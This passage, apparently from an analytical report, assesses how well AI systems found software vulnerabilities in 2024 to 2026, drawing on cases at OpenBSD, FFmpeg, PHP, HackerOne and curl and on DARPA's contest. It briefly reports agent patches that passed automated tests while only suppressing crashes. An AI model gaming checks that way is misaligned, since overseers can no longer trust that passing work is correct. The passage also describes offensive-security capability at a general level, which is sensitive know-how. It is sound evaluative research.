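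The test on 7,000 entry points gives a rough idea of how much the model itself had improved. With one run from each entry point, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two lowest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. By this measure, the chance of success per run was about 8.5 percent for Mythos Preview and 4 percent for Opus 4.6, though each Mythos Preview run may also have used more computation. Extra runs of Opus 4.6 could partly close this gap. The comparison doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would have found the flaws behind the additional crashes on a second or third try, or would never have found them.

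### The OpenBSD flaw and the case for insight

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was in code that lets one computer tell another which parts of a transmission have arrived. Anyone who could connect to an affected machine could crash it.

The flaw combines two errors. The code checked only one end of the range that a message reported as received, which normally did no harm. It could also write through a null pointer, which points to no valid memory, but only if the same number was both below one limit and above another. A reviewer could reasonably have dismissed that as impossible. But OpenBSD compared these numbers by a method that gives wrong answers when they are extremely far apart, and the missing check let a sender supply a number that appeared to meet both conditions.

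Programmers have been forgetting range checks and overflowing integers for decades, so the find fits the prediction by one of Ptacek's colleagues that AI would produce variations on documented themes. The search took about a thousand runs, so a supporter of the search claim could credit persistence for the find.

An agent looking in the right place may have had a much better than 1 in 1,000 chance of finding this flaw. If each of the thousand runs started from a different file, nearly all of them were looking elsewhere, and perhaps only one had a fair opportunity to find it. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true chance above about 2.5 percent, and the real figure could be very high. On that reading, Anthropic spent most of its money on breadth, and the successful run did the difficult part without much repetition.

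Random trial and error is poorly suited to what that run did, because neither error crashes the machine on its own. A fuzzer that triggered the first would get no sign of progress. The agent had to keep track of a harmless mistake, recognise that an apparently impossible condition mattered, and see that faulty arithmetic connected the two. The older models' failure in Semgrep's test also suggests that finding the flaw takes more than random trial and error, though several runs per model are too few to rule out a success rate of a few percent.

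The OpenBSD find took insight as well as search. Breadth got an agent to the right file, but the agent then needed reasoning that people who had worked on this code since 1998 either hadn't done or hadn't finished. This weakens the search claim less than it seems to, because that claim is about 2024 and 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and the fact that it needed less repetition doesn't show that earlier models did too.

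### FFmpeg and FreeBSD

Almost every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, a video-processing library. Researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz software like it, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a very common video format.

A programmer made the mistake in 2003 by using a particular number in a table to mean that a position had no owner. Nobody had considered that an owner might one day have that number. The mistake became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. It shows up only when a single frame contains tens of thousands of separate pieces, whereas a frame of normal video has a handful. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it, and consider this a sign of a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier tools.

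The mistake is similar to the one behind Big Sleep's first find, in SQLite. In both programs, the developers gave −1 a special meaning, and other code treated it as an ordinary value. This kind of mistake is well known, so a reader who knows about it can look for it directly. A fuzzer has to assemble an absurd video by chance, with no feedback that it is getting closer. The AI systems therefore have a real advantage over fuzzing, but much of it comes from knowing about a common mistake. The SQLite case also shows that claims that fuzzers missed a flaw for years can be misleading, because the fuzzers had not been testing the affected code at all.

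Anthropic's FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several other important flaws, three of which the developers had fixed by the time of the report. The 16-year-old flaw wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared computer, but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

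The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD was much more dangerous. It was in the server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, and it let an attacker with no account on the machine take complete control of it. Mythos Preview also wrote the exploit without human help. Yet the flaw was a textbook buffer overflow, so it took less insight to recognise than the other two. Its survival fits the RAND study's third explanation, that some flaws last because nobody is looking. A program that reads every file in an operating system is well suited to finding such flaws, and the FreeBSD case is the clearest example of coverage among Anthropic's three.

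The ages of these flaws aren't directly comparable with the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues calculated, because Anthropic chose its examples from thousands of reports, and any large collection of flaws will include a few very old ones.

### Small models and the right piece of code

All eight of the small, cheap models that AISLE tested recognised the FreeBSD overflow, so finding old flaws may not require an expensive new model.

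If small models can recognise a flaw whenever they see it, somebody with enough patience can use them to find it, because a simple script can hand a cheap model every function in an operating system, one after another. This weakens the usual objection that AISLE gave the models the right code, while Mythos Preview had to find it. Anthropic's own method also gave each agent a file to start from.

But AISLE's detailed clues are harder to automate. A script could repeat the search once for each of twenty common mistakes, at twenty times the cost. That would probably be enough to find the FreeBSD flaw, since any list of common mistakes would include buffer overflows. It would help less with the OpenBSD flaw, where the useful clue is that two particular errors matter in combination, and anyone who can write that clue has already done most of the work of finding the flaw.

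False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose only one of a project's 10,000 functions contains a flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also flags 5 percent of the sound functions, will produce one correct report and about 500 wrong ones. A test that uses only flawed code can't reveal this weakness. An agent can rule out the wrong reports by trying to trigger each supposed flaw, but this requires building a working demonstration, which is harder than recognising a flaw.

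AISLE's result is best understood as evidence about the last step of the search. It suggests that finding the FreeBSD flaw depended much more on coverage than on a new model, which is consistent with the nature of the flaw. For OpenBSD, only one of eight models succeeded when given good clues, which suggests that recognizing the flaw was itself difficult.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The most consequential case so far involved PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical memory errors, together called PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the errors let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. The first could corrupt memory when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. The second, a use-after-free, the same type of error that Heelan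 and o3 had found in Linux, could occur after a program failed partway through a request.

People had long known about this general danger. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that reported the first flaw, starts in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable flaw connected with PHP's memory limit. He considered it so serious that he kept his exploit private, and two companies later developed their own exploits.

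A human also partly discovered the new flaw. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of PHP's developers noticed the first signs of it while fixing a problem that the security firm Quarkslab had reported from its 2024 audit of PHP. The developers thought the flaw might be exploitable but couldn't find a concrete way to exploit it. They had several ideas for a fix, but each had serious drawbacks, and the work stalled for months. The Foundation, which employs some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure.

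An AI-assisted audit changed the PHP developers' view of how dangerous the problem was. Calif began the audit on July 30, 2026, as part of a programme in which OpenAI supports security work on open-source software. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the old problem to run code on a server. The PHP developers then made the repair their top priority. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif's use of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, also describes the model's role as key.

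AI contributed more to exploitation than to discovery here. Someone already knew that PHP could mishandle memory at its limit, but there was no known way to exploit this. The audit also paired a capable model with people who knew the history of PHP's flaws well. It is hard to say how much of the insight was theirs, and Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that Calif credited another of its finders with the initial discovery and the exploit. PHP2Shell is therefore better evidence of what experts could do with AI in 2026 than of what a model could do alone.

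Several groups found the same problem at almost the same time. OpenAI reported it independently on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24. In the RAND data, by contrast, outsiders rarely found the same flaws as BUSBY. OpenAI's programme had drawn attention to PHP, and at least one outside team was using OpenAI's model, which partly explains the overlap. But if groups with similar models tend to find the same flaws, an attacker who keeps a zero-day secret can no longer expect it to last for years.

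Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attacks succeeded, but the widespread attacks many people had feared had not happened. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

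### Missing failures and interested authors

Most of these accounts come from companies that built the models. Google described the flaws that Big Sleep found, Anthropic described those that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview found, and Calif made its discovery in a programme run by OpenAI. These companies have the best access to the details, and the flaws they reported are real, since the developers of SQLite, OpenBSD and PHP fixed them. But the companies choose which discoveries to publish and how much detail to give.

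Anthropic published only a selection of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. One reason it gave was that developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them as of April 2026, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unpatched vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden report and promised to release the report within 135 days of telling the developers. A fingerprint proves that the report existed in that form when the fingerprint was published, but it can't show whether the flaw is serious or how many other reports turned out to be worthless.

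The larger gap in these case reports is the lack of information about unsuccessful searches. Anthropic's $20,000 for OpenBSD paid for a search that found a remarkable flaw. If only one such search in ten finds a flaw of that quality, each one costs about $200,000. Outsiders can't work out that figure without knowing how many searches failed. A fair comparison would also give human experts the same program and budget, as Nosco and colleagues did when they compared broad and narrow searches. None of these case reports includes such a comparison.

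Earlier in 2026, before it added OpenAI's tools, the PHP Foundation arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos. The Foundation credits reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the danger clear, so the earlier scan may have missed it. Knowing how many runs that scan made, and whether any of them examined the memory limit, would help in judging the model as much as knowing about its success on OpenBSD. The Foundation also says that PHP's security team had published 15 vulnerabilities since July 1 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

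## Bug-bounty rankings and contests

In August 2024 the company XBOW gave its AI system and five professional penetration testers the same 104 tasks, a direct comparison with human experts that reports of individual finds don't provide. Over the next year XBOW moved on to live websites, where its system competed with thousands of human bug hunters.

### XBOW against five professionals

XBOW's founder described the test in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024). Several security firms wrote CTFs for the test, covering the common kinds of web application flaws. Because the tasks were new, nobody could look up the answers and no model had seen them in training.

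The five testers ranged from junior to principal, the most senior post, and had 40 hours to solve as many tasks as they could. Federico Muttis, the principal tester, had more than 20 years of experience and solved 85 percent of the tasks. XBOW also solved 85 percent, and it finished in 28 minutes. The second-best tester solved 59 percent. Together, the five testers solved 87.5 percent, so the other four added only about three tasks to Muttis's total.

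Forty hours for 104 tasks is about 23 minutes per task, so the test favoured quick work on many problems over long work on one. The 28 minutes are also a poor measure of effort, because a computer can work on many tasks at once and de Moor doesn't report how many attempts the system made. XBOW beat everyone on the easy and medium tasks. On the hardest ones, Muttis came first and XBOW second, ahead of the other four testers. De Moor argues that most real vulnerabilities resemble the easier tasks. If so, a system like XBOW could find many flaws without matching the best human tester on the hard ones.

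A similar split appeared two years later in contests on the training platform Hack The Box. Teams that used AI solved tasks faster, but the top human team solved more of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

### Choosing among hundreds of thousands of websites

Bug-bounty participants have to choose their own targets, which may not contain a flaw, whereas every task in the 2024 test supplied a target that did. XBOW first had its system search open-source web applications with access to their source code, and the system found zero-days. XBOW then entered it on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their live systems. There the system could no longer read the code and had to probe each site from outside.

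XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published in June 2025, describes how the company chose targets. HackerOne listed hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up could afford to test. XBOW collected the web addresses that each programme allowed outsiders to attack and scored them on the site's appearance, its technology, its login forms, the number of pages or functions the system could reach, and any protective filters in front of it.

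Companies often run several copies of the same site, such as one for customers and others for testing, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in the rest. XBOW's software therefore compared page text and took screenshots to find and group near-duplicate sites, so that the system could focus on distinct targets.

The system then looked for flaws and passed each suspected one to a validator, XBOW's name for a verifier. Some validators were ordinary programs. Cross-site scripting, for example, is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, so the validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the code had run. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who worked on XBOW, credits such non-AI checks for its success in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW's own account adds that other validators did use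 a language model. De Moor put the rate of false findings at between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw, in an interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*

XBOW described the system as needing no human input, but people helped it interpret the programmes' rules, which were often hard for software to read. One programme didn't allow automatic scanners, so it expelled XBOW. XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne required for automated tools. It isn't clear how many findings the team held back, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the reports would have been without this review.

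De Moor told CyberScoop that the system had a time budget for each task, and that a task needing more than 100 attempts was a sign that engineers should improve the model's set-up. Even with these limits, the system cost more to run than it earned in bounties.

### What became of 1,060 reports

XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time of its June 2025 account. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044.

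| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company accepted the report but had not resolved the flaw |
| New | 33 | Nobody had yet dealt with the report |
| Pending | 125 | The company was still reviewing it |
| Duplicate | 208 | The flaw was already known from another report |
| Informative | 209 | The company didn't treat the finding as a flaw to fix |
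| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or outside the rules |

XBOW also wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which these figures contradict. Of the 886 reports that were no longer new or pending, companies accepted 433, or 49 percent. Another 23 percent were duplicates, which suggests that the system often found real flaws that others had found first. The remaining 28 percent were marked informative or not applicable. Some of the informative reports described real flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software.

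An acceptance rate of one half is good for an automatic tool on unfamiliar live systems, but it is much lower than you would expect from the validators' false-finding rate. This is partly because a validator can confirm that a flaw exists but not that the company wants it reported.

XBOW lists 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low severity ratings for the last 90 days. Two thirds were medium or low, but a third were critical or high, so the system's findings were not all trivial. The ratings cover 885 reports, about twice as many as companies had accepted since XBOW began, so many must belong to duplicates, undecided reports or reports that companies rejected. The 296 critical and high ratings therefore can't be read as 296 serious new flaws.

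### How HackerOne's score rewards volume

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation, a running total of points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker gains 7 points when a company accepts a report and nothing when it marks one as informative. The hacker loses 10 points for spam and 5 for a report that is not applicable, unless the hacker withdraws it first. XBOW's team had withdrawn most of its 36 not-applicable reports.

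These rules make it worthwhile to submit uncertain reports. Suppose a company accepts a report with probability p and otherwise marks it not applicable. The expected gain is 7p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. If the company marks some of the failed reports as informative instead, the threshold is lower.

A bounty earns extra points, from 10 if it is small by the programme's standards to 50 if it is far above the programme's average. A $1,000 bounty from a company that usually pays $200 can therefore earn more points than a $20,000 bounty from a company that usually pays $25,000. This makes a researcher's point total a poor measure of the value of what they found.

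At 7 points each, 433 accepted reports would be worth about 3,000 points before any bounties, although reports to some unpaid programmes earn no points. A hunter who earned the top bonus on every report would get 57 points for each and need about 53 reports to match that total. Finding that many exceptional flaws in a few months would be extraordinary, but a machine is well suited to filing hundreds of ordinary reports.

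Long before XBOW arrived, HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledged that the reputation total sometimes hid quality behind quantity, and introduced two averages to correct for this. Signal is the average reputation per report, and Impact is the average per bounty, on a scale up to 50. CyberScoop reported a score of around 17 for XBOW, apparently its Impact, which is close to the 15 points given for a bounty somewhat below a programme's average.

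In June 2025, XBOW led HackerOne's ranking for the United States. Prins, in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, specifies that this ranking measured reputation. In August, Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also come first in the worldwide ranking for the second quarter. That ranking covered three months of work, not whole careers. Waisman concluded that an AI could "perform at the highest level of security research". A points total can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't separate a few brilliant finds from many routine ones.

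### What HackerOne and human hunters said

Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He said they missed, for example, a loophole in a company's workflow that lets somebody do something nobody intended. The online shop's invoice flaw is a simple example of this.

HackerOne then split its ranking so that individuals no longer competed with companies. Prins explained that many individual hunters also used AI but worked alone, while XBOW had several people and venture funding. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, he added that automated hunters did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, but individual researchers still found most high-impact flaws.

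Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, a rival platform, similarly said that the flaws such systems found varied widely in their effects but were all easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, called the finds "surface material", though she wouldn't call them rudimentary. De Moor disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples. XBOW had already mentioned one previously unknown flaw, in a product companies use for remote access, that affected more than 2,000 machines.

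The harshest criticism came from a former security researcher who was building a competing company, and so had a commercial reason to play down XBOW's results. *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026) reports that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 since February 2024, and that most of the programmes it reported to paid nothing. According to a colleague of the writer's, 90 percent of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting, but this is hard to check because XBOW's reports are mostly hidden. The earnings are stronger evidence, since they average less than $100 for each of XBOW's 433 accepted reports.

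The critic also points out that largely the same freelance hunters still led the rankings in 2026, even though much better models were available. Many used AI but seemed to do most of the difficult work themselves. The hunters led partly because XBOW stopped trying to climb the ranking in August 2025. But if topping it had required only a good model and some software, other companies could have taken XBOW's place.

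HackerOne's chief executive later argued that people who all search with the same models share the same blind spots, which might leave human hunters an advantage (Sprague, 2026, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*). Her business depends on hunters, but the argument is plausible, since a hundred copies of a model may miss what one person with unusual knowledge notices.

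Breadth and choice of target probably account for most of XBOW's rank. Its system could test thousands of sites, and XBOW scored sites to direct it to those most likely to be worth the effort. Programmes that pay nothing also attract less competition. The rank shows that the system worked outside the laboratory and produced hundreds of reports that companies found useful, but not how it fared on well-defended sites. XBOW called the programmes' targets hardened, but its scoring included defences as a factor, and the company hasn't said whether strong defences raised or lowered a site's score. It also hasn't said how many sites it tested without finding anything.

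### DARPA's contest with planted flaws

The US military research agency DARPA ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which entrants couldn't choose their targets. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on past ones, in real open-source programs. Each system had to find flaws, prove them with an input that made the program misbehave, and write patches. A team could spend up to $85,000 on computers and $50,000 on language models.

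The finalists' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the entrants had found 37 percent of the planted flaws. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for them. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched (*SoK*, 2026).

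DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. This overstates the cost of discovery because it includes patching and because several teams found the same flaws, but it also leaves out two years of engineers' time.

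Zhang and colleagues, who include organisers and members of the winning team, tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. They ran ordinary fuzzers, without any language model, for up to six hours on each part of a program that they knew to be vulnerable. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C, a language prone to memory errors, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the inputs had to satisfy more complicated rules.

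The language models made a difference on the rest. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Some of these flaws lay behind encoded text, compressed data or complex file formats, and a model could read the code and work out what input would reach them. But for 15 of the 22 flaws in this group, the system was given a recent code change that contained the flaw, which narrowed the search, as the starting point had for Big Sleep's first find.

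Differences in reliability were the main reason the teams' scores diverged. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits in second place. One of the programs, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and the systems of Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori scored few further points once they had to handle it. Another system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, then ran out of memory and stopped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tasks rewarded coverage more than difficulty, and that a system that applied basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

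Breadth therefore mattered here too, but unlike on HackerOne, the organisers chose the targets, and a system did well if it could keep working through all of them. The result is good evidence that fully automatic discovery was practical in 2025, but weaker evidence of insight, since standard tools could find more than half of the flaws.

The contest also exposed a weakness in automatic checks of patches. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but a patch that stops the crash may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave each planted flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its patches passed every automatic test in 53 cases, but human reviewers judged 20 of those patches to be wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program was supposed to do.

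After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects when the programme ended in March 2026. The prize rules encouraged breadth. A team could earn up to $200,000 but no more than $10,000 per project, so it needed at least 20 projects to earn the full amount.

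### Ten testers and ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran a more realistic comparison in which ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers scored the agents on the same length of time. Every valid finding earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Confirming a flaw without exploiting it earned fewer points.

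The researchers built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others. It keeps notes and a task list, restarts with a summary when its working memory fills up, and checks each finding before submitting it. One version, which used several companies' models, submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and came second with 95.2 points to the winner's 111.4. Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11.

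ARTEMIS's second place reflected the complexity of the flaws it found as well as their number. Two people each had 13 valid findings, and one of them scored less than ARTEMIS because that person's flaws were simpler. Lin and colleagues note that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. However, the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

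The best evidence for the value of persistence comes from running GPT-5 in different systems. It scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a simpler system called CyAgent. On a standard set of CTFs, ARTEMIS and CyAgent had performed about equally well with the same model. ARTEMIS evidently helped GPT-5 keep going on a large network rather than making it better at individual puzzles. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours. With only one run of each configuration, luck may explain some of the gap.

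ARTEMIS also started another agent to investigate whenever a scan turned up something interesting, and at its peak it had eight working in parallel. One of the human testers, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

The best people were better at using a first flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and move on. In one case it submitted minor weaknesses in a remote-control product and missed the flaw that gave control of the machine behind it. Eight of the ten people found that flaw, which required using a graphical interface. ARTEMIS did better on an old server whose pages modern browsers would not display. The people gave up on it, but ARTEMIS used text commands to break in.

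Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough hints, it found all four. They infer that its main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, and that carrying out the attack was less of a problem. This fits poorly with a simple division between easy discovery and hard exploitation. But none of the four flaws needed the kind of exploit chain that defeats browser or phone defences, so the result is little evidence about the hardest exploits.

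Together, the ten people found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. A group with varied habits thus covered much more of the network than any single person or agent. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show how well ARTEMIS could avoid detection.

### Narrow and broad searches of web targets

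Wiz, a security company, and Irregular, a lab that tests AI models, examined the choice of target directly in Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*. They built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and an experienced tester confirmed that all ten were solvable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each attempted them as capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

When the agents received one website at a time, all three models solved the same nine. Each success cost less than $10, and often less than $1, including the cost of failed runs. Some of these tasks were based on real flaws that had earned bounties of up to $27,500. On three of the nine sites, the agents succeeded in 30 to 60 percent of runs. At a 30 percent success rate, five runs give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, so repeating runs was a cheap way to make up for failures.

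The researchers also gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the websites and let them decide where to look. The agents solved fewer tasks this way, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site, tried superficial tests and often left promising leads before examining them properly, whereas the human tester narrowed the search after seeing something interesting.

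XBOW's system avoided much of this problem because separate software ranked the targets before the agent worked on each one. A long list of targets helps if something divides it into narrow jobs, but a single agent given the whole list may do badly. Wiz tested only models from the second half of 2025 and expected better agents to improve on this.

No model solved the tenth task, which required looking for leaked passwords in the history of public code on another website. The agents kept attacking the target itself, and more attempts of that kind would not have helped because the passwords were elsewhere.

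Wiz saw the same failure in a real investigation. One of its security products had flagged a machine that showed visitors only an error page. The investigators gave an agent about five addresses that an earlier scan had found on the machine. The agent tried sophisticated attacks on them for an hour, taking about 500 actions, and found nothing. A person then decided that the agent was looking in the wrong place and searched more broadly, using an ordinary tool to scan a much longer list of possible addresses. Within about five minutes, they found an exposed administration page that still had its default password.

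## What maintainers report and what the counts show

The people who maintain a program have to check every flaw reported in it, and a false report can take them hours. They therefore have less reason than AI companies to praise AI tools. The most detailed account comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. curl has about 176,000 lines of code, and Stenberg roughly estimates that thirty billion copies are running in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

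### From false reports to useful ones

curl began paying bounties in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid just over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a real vulnerability. In earlier years, according to Stenberg, more than 15 percent had. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour and sometimes as long as three hours. At an hour per person, the team was spending 60 to 80 hours for every real flaw.

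Useful AI findings arrived a few weeks later. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real flaw in curl. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) calls this the first accurate report curl had received that seemed to come from AI. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with an AI code scanner called ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of AISLE sent others. By mid-October the list of possible problems had grown to 809, and the curl team had confirmed and fixed roughly 120 of them, or about 15 percent.

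Most of these were small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables or memory that the program never released. One had gone unnoticed for over a decade. Stenberg thinks the scanner's broad coverage was one of the main reasons it found so many. Older analysis tools need a working build of the program, and curl can be combined with too many operating systems and libraries for anyone to build every combination. The AI scanner read the source code without building it, so it reached code that hardly any other tool had checked.

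This is unusually direct evidence for breadth, because curl's developers were already running six conventional analysis tools and fixing everything those tools reported. But breadth doesn't explain every find. One reported problem was that curl's code for telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, broke the protocol's rules. Finding it required knowing those rules as well as reading the code.

False reports kept coming. Curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, and left HackerOne until March. The reports it received after returning were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities. That percentage was three times the 2025 figure, so curl was receiving roughly six times as many reports of confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost every reporter was using AI.

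Better models probably explain much of the improvement. But ending the bounty also removed the reward for sending in guesses, so the change in quality doesn't measure the tools alone.

### One flaw from Mythos Preview

On May 6, 2026, curl received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos Preview. Stenberg had been waiting for access to the model, but someone who already had it ran the scan for him. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team accepted one, of low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives, because they described limitations already covered in curl's documentation. Epoch AI counts all four rejected claims as false positives. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

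Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had.

curl was a hard test because so many people had already searched it. It had been through years of fuzzing and several paid audits. In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Each search removes the flaws that it finds easiest, and the next one has to work with what is left. If Mythos Preview had been able to find every flaw the earlier tools had found, but nothing else, it would have come back with an empty list. The scan therefore measured how much the model added to its predecessors, which may be much less than it could have found in fresh code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds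 Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry also attributed the result to curl's robust security.

However, curl still had many undiscovered flaws. Its next release, in June, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, one of them more than 25 years old, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. The Mythos Preview scan had found only one of the 18. Most of the others were probably already in the code the model examined, since the median age of curl's vulnerabilities was over six years.

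The scan's method may explain some of these misses. In Anthropic's own searches, the model could run the program to test suspected flaws. On curl, several agents read files in parallel, and the model checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source code. This was also only a first scan, and even a good model may have a small chance of finding a rare flaw in one pass.

### Diminishing returns at curl

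Stenberg first noticed diminishing returns in October 2025, when he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, after working through the 809 issues, that the easy fixes were mostly done. Later searches of curl usually produced much shorter lists. In June 2026, for example, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and produced 22 issues, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

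| Search | Reported | Accepted by curl's team |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, autumn 2025 | 809 possible problems | About 120 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, low severity |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability at first count |
| AISLE, late August 2026 | 29 issues | 6 vulnerabilities within days, all low severity |
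| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, all low severity |

On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. By the next day AISLE had submitted 29 reports, and curl accepted six of them in time for its next release. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as proof that a specialised system can beat the leading labs' tools. Fort is describing his own company's product, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, confirms that most of the long queue of unchecked reports came from AISLE.

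The comparison wasn't controlled. Nobody has published what each search cost, and several AISLE engineers had been studying curl for about a year, so some of the insight may have been theirs. Still, the episode fits the pattern from fuzzing, where changing the method can overcome diminishing returns.

On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic also found a use-after-free in curl, using the company's new OSS Scanner. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. curl rated it high severity, the first flaw to get that rating since October 2023. So the empty list in August had evidently meant only that one set-up had stopped finding flaws.

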